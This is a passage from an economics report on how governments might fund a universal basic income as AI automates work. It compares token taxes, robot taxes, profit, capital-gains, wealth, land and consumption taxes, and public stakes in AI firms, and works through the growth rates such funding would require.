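Multiplying the 4.5 points by the gap between the two tax rates, 17.4%, gives an effect on the deficit of 0.79% of output. Public services also become slightly more expensive compared with other goods, which brings the total to 0.87%.

The result depends most on the fourth step. If the state froze public services such as schools and hospitals at their present level, the deficit would shrink by 1.5% of output instead, and private consumption would grow by 17%. Between these extremes, public services could grow by 7.3% without widening the deficit.

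The gap between the tax rates also affects the deficit. It is about 7 points in Luxembourg, where the deficit grows by 0.41% of output, and 29 points in Slovakia, where it grows by 1.43%. Automating public services faster does not help, because the extra income again goes to capital.

The model does not include a UBI, but two of its other assumptions matter for one. The first is that everyone who wants a job has one, so Bastani and colleagues probably understate the problem if AI causes unemployment. The second is that pensions and other cash benefits grow as fast as the economy. If they rose only with prices, their cost would fall by 2% of output, more than enough to cover the larger deficit. A UBI that rose only with prices would also become easier to afford as it fell behind other incomes.

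A UBI of $12,000 per American adult would cost about 11% of GDP, so a deficit of 0.87% of output is small by comparison. If automation is mild, the loss of revenue from wages is therefore a secondary problem. In the strong version of the automation argument, the state has to tax something other than wages.

### Taxes on the use of AI

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) lists several American proposals for taxing the use of AI. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge per token. Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, wanted a token tax to pay for a fund for workers. Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, proposed a 10% surcharge on what customers pay for tokens. Amodei has mentioned a 3% levy on revenue from the use of models.

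A fixed tax per token could soon exceed the price of the tokens. The writer Dave Friedman, a critic of Cuban's idea, notes that token prices have fallen about 200-fold a year. At that pace, a million tokens that cost $10 today would cost 5 cents in a year, and a $1 tax on them would go from 10% of the price to 20 times the price. A tax set as a percentage of the price, as Weinberg proposes, avoids this.

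Companies could also avoid a tax per token by changing how their software divides text, so that the same document contains fewer tokens. If the tax applied only to American providers, customers could switch to foreign ones.

Any tax on AI use discourages helpful uses as well as those that replace workers. A hospital would pay it on software that helps nurses with their paperwork. In Wossnig's model, if AI companies respond to the tax by offering less AI, output is eventually about a fifth lower. Revenue still rises with the tax rate, at least up to 40%. The size of the output loss is illustrative, since there is no past tax of this kind to estimate it from.

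Economists disagree about whether there will be much to tax. Growiec and colleagues expect AI software to become so plentiful that nearly all the income goes to the owners of scarce chips and robots, in which case a token tax would raise almost nothing. Wossnig assumes that a few companies will keep charging far more for their models than it costs to run them. Growiec's outcome is more likely if there are free models of similar quality, and Wossnig's is more likely if a few companies remain dominant.

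### Robots and permits

Bill Gates is the best-known advocate of a tax on robots. A factory cannot easily avoid the tax by moving its robots abroad, since it needs them where the work is. But a business could dispute what counts as a robot, since the term clearly covers a mechanical arm but may not cover a self-service checkout.

The tax would raise little money if robots became ordinary goods that many firms make, because competition would keep profits low. In Wossnig's model, a 15% tax on income from robots brings in 1.5% of output.

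A robot tax makes automation less profitable, so firms will automate less. That is a loss if the robots would have made the country much richer. But Bastani and colleagues cite research by Acemoglu and others, who argue that the American tax system favours machines so strongly that firms automate too much. A modest tax might then mostly prevent automation that replaces workers without saving much. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas want a tax on automated tasks for a similar reason.

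Growiec and colleagues describe a more drastic idea from the AI Futures Project. Countries would agree to cap total production of robots and computing power, auction permits and share the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". Companies would have to pay before they built anything, which would make evasion harder. The scheme would deliberately slow automation, and would work only if the main AI countries joined.

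### Company profits

Countries already tax profits, but companies can often choose where to report them. Suppose a British subsidiary of an American AI company has sales of £100 million and costs of £70 million. If it also pays its parent £28 million to use the model, its British profit falls from £30 million to £2 million. A 25% tax then raises £0.5 million instead of £7.5 million.

Another difficulty is that the leading AI developers may not have profits yet. Wossnig reports that OpenAI spends well over a dollar for every dollar of revenue and that the leading companies do not expect consistent profits until about 2029 or 2030. Profits at chipmakers and at firms that use AI to cut staff may come sooner. A levy on revenue would raise money earlier, but companies that were losing money would also have to pay it.

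*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) proposes a surcharge on the concentrated AI profits of large firms. The money would go to workers with little wealth and to households in occupations exposed to AI, so the payments would not be a UBI.

In theory, a tax on profits far above the normal return does little to discourage investment, because the investment remains worthwhile after tax. That argument is weaker for AI developers, because they spend billions on models that may fail, and investors take that risk in the hope of very large profits.

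### Capital gains and wealth

A capital gains tax is a tax on the increase in an asset's value, usually paid when the owner sells. Amodei names it as a possible source of funding for long-term income support. It could raise money from AI founders and early investors even while their companies report losses.

The easiest way to avoid a capital gains tax is not to sell. A founder whose shares have risen from almost nothing to $10 billion would owe $2 billion at a rate of 20%, but only after selling them. Until then, the founder can borrow against the shares to pay for personal spending. Under American law, heirs usually owe nothing on gains made before they inherited. The tax may slow automation somewhat by reducing the reward for starting or funding an AI company, and it discourages investors from moving money out of old firms into new ones.

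Owners would owe a yearly wealth tax even if they sold nothing, but they could still reduce what they owe. Based on earlier research, Wossnig assumes that they declare less wealth and that each percentage point of tax moves about 2% of household shareholdings abroad. In the model, a 2% tax still makes wealth far more equal, partly because share prices don't fall when owners hand shares to the state, so the real effect would probably be smaller.

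### Land, electricity and consumption

Nobody can move land abroad, and taxing it does not reduce the supply. A land tax would therefore hardly slow automation, although the owners of data centres and robot factories would pay it. Several economists, including Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, have discussed it as a way to raise money in an age of AI, and Altman wanted it to fund the cash part of his American Equity Fund. Landowners could dispute the valuation, because it is hard to separate the value of a plot from the value of the buildings and roads on it.

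The larger problem with taxing land and other natural resources is how little they earn. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate of less than 5% of national income. Even a 100% tax on that income would pay for less than half of a UBI costing 11% of GDP, unless AI made land much more valuable.

Electricity is easy to measure, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has argued for a tax on the energy that data centres use. Developers could avoid part of the tax by making their models more efficient, which would help the environment but reduce revenue. They could also avoid it by building data centres abroad.

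A consumption tax doesn't depend on where a company reports its profits, because the owners pay the tax when they spend the money at home. They pay much less if they save most of it. Growiec and colleagues also warn that the tax could fail if AI systems eventually used a large part of the economy's resources for purposes other than human consumption.

### Public stakes in AI companies

The state could also own part of the AI companies, as in the public wealth fund that OpenAI proposed. If it holds shares in the parent company, it has a claim on worldwide profits, wherever the company books them. A company could still try to escape a compulsory transfer of shares by moving its headquarters or putting its best business into a new firm. Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal to base contributions on sales within the country, which a company can't move so easily.

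Giving up shares reduces what founders and investors can expect to earn, so it may slow AI development much as a profit tax might. The state can avoid this problem by buying the shares at the market price, but it has to raise the money first.

*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2025) gives Singapore and Abu Dhabi as examples of states that get money from investments as well as taxes. Singapore's government may spend up to half of the expected long-run return on its reserves. A country with large reserves can buy stakes in AI companies, while one with large debts would have to borrow more to do so.

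### How much AI income a UBI would need

Growiec and colleagues point out that an equal payment on its own leaves the variance of incomes (the average squared distance from the mean) unchanged. In the earlier example of three adults who each get 12,000, the payment alone doesn't change the gaps between their incomes in money terms. The 20% tax that funds it shrinks every gap by a fifth and the variance by 36%. The payment still matters a great deal to the person who had nothing, and it makes incomes more equal relative to the average, which lowers the Gini coefficient, another common measure of inequality.

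Nayebi calculated how productive AI would have to be to fund a UBI from the income it generates. With the terms that describe the structure of the economy combined into a single number, *m*, the formula is:

*P* = (*b* / (*q* × (1 − *c*) × *m*))^*σ*

- *P* is the productivity AI needs on the tasks that machines can do, as a multiple of automation before AI.
- *b* is the cost of the UBI as a share of GDP.
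- *q* is the share of AI income, after running costs, that the state collects.
- *c* is the share of AI income that goes on running costs.
- *m* is the share of GDP that automated capital earns at the starting level of productivity.
- *σ* measures how easily one kind of task can substitute for another.

Nayebi's main case is a UBI of $12,000 per American adult, so *b* is 0.11. Nayebi assumes that the state collects 14.5% (the effective federal tax rate on corporate profits), that running costs take 60%, and that *σ* is 0.66. The published results imply that *m* is about 0.14. The fraction in brackets is then about 13.5, and raising it to the power of 0.66 gives 5.6, so AI would have to make machines 5.6 times as productive to pay for the UBI. If the state collected 33%, they would have to be 3.2 times as productive.

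But the first of these answers is impossible. If running costs take 60% of AI's total income and the state collects 14.5% of the rest, the state gets only 5.8% of the total. Raising 11% of GDP would then require AI income of 190% of GDP, more than the whole country produces. If the state collected 33% of the rest, AI income would have to be 83% of GDP, which is possible only if almost all income came from machines.

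With running costs this high, a state that collects less than 27.5% could never fund the UBI from AI income, however capable AI became. The tax rates Nayebi uses for comparison, those of the United States, Sweden and Norway, are all too low. Cheaper computing would help, but even if AI cost nothing to run, a state collecting 14.5% would need AI to earn 76% of GDP. Nayebi's main conclusion is that a government cannot simply wait for better AI and must also collect a larger share of the income. This calculation supports that conclusion more strongly than the published figures do, though it does not predict when AI could fund the UBI.

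Wossnig's simulation of 2,000 households supports the same conclusion. In it, a state that promises a universal income but charges only a 15% income tax accumulates debt without limit, even if it owns many of the machines. With a 30% tax it stays solvent, but a UBI funded by income tax hardly changes who owns the country's wealth.

### Profits in a few countries, lost jobs in many

Most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, but their products can replace workers almost anywhere. An American UBI funded by a tax on these companies would not pay a clerk in Britain or Nigeria who lost their job to AI.

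Wossnig simulated a country like Britain that buys its AI from a foreign company. Each year the company charges licence fees worth about 13% of the country's output. If nobody taxes these fees, the company can use the money to buy local businesses, and foreigners end up owning 69% of the country's capital.

| Policy | Revenue, as a share of output | Capital in foreign hands |
|---|---|---|
| No special tax | 0% | 69% |
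| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI services sold in the country | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% tax on licence fees sent abroad, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |
| Robot tax and AI levy together | 5.2% | 48% |

The best of these would pay for less than half of a UBI costing 11% of GDP. Even if the state took the entire fee, it would have little left after paying for the UBI. But the 13% is an assumption, and Wossnig finds that the fees could approach half of output if AI companies gained more power over prices and took over more of the economy. The ownership figures are probably too high, because they assume the company spends all its income in the country. If it took half the money home, it would buy fewer businesses.

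The levy raises the same amount whether the servers are in London or Oregon, since it applies to what British customers buy. But the company can book the sale through a country with low taxes. In another of Wossnig's simulations, this cuts the revenue raised by a larger set of taxes from 7.6% of output to 5.3%. A 30% tax on licence fees would also break many treaties, which often cap such taxes at 15% or less. Britain already has a 2% tax on digital services, and the United States has objected to it.

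Bastani and colleagues find that foreign ownership also worsens the European deficit if only the owners' home countries tax the income. In that case, if foreigners own all the machines that AI adds, the deficit grows by 2.9% of output instead of 0.87%. It grows by 0.8% if European governments tax the income where the machines operate.

Some countries would be unable to tax the gains from AI. If an American bank replaces a call centre in Manila with AI, the Philippines loses the wages, but the bank buys the AI in the United States. A Philippine levy on AI services would not apply, so people there would get a share of the gains only if another country agreed to send them money. Growiec and colleagues cite the historian Yuval Noah Harari's view that full automation would require a global UBI. It would transfer much more money between countries than governments have ever agreed to, and rivalry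 over AI makes such an agreement less likely.

### How fast the economy would have to grow

Optimists argue that rapid growth will make a basic income easier to fund, because a small share of a huge economy can be worth more than a large share of today's. This is true, but how much growth is needed depends on what else the government wants to pay for.

In the example at the start of this section, a country with an income of 100 collected 28.6 in tax. Suppose it spends all of this on existing services and wants to add a UBI that costs 11. Suppose also that over the next ten years workers' share of income falls from 52% to 30%, and tax rates stay the same. The table shows how fast the economy would have to grow each year, after inflation, to fund the UBI by the end of that period.

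| Other public spending | UBI stays at 11 | UBI grows with the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Does not grow | 4.8% | 7.6% |
| Grows half as much as the economy | 9.2% | Impossible |
| Grows as much as the economy | Impossible | Impossible |

Rich countries usually grow by about 2% a year. Growth of 4.8% a year would be very high for a decade, and would be enough only if schools, hospitals and pensions got no extra money. Total wages would still fall slightly, from 52 to 48, although the economy would be 60% larger. The 10–20% a year that Amodei thinks possible would cover every case in the table except the impossible ones. In those, spending is a fixed share of the economy, larger than the share the state collects, so no growth rate is high enough.

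Higher taxes on capital would help more than growth. If the country taxed capital income at 37%, the same rate as wages, its revenue would no longer depend on workers' share of income. It could then let other spending grow with the economy and still fund a UBI of 11 if the economy grew by 2.8% a year. But owners might invest less or move their money abroad, and the economy might then grow by less than 2.8% a year.
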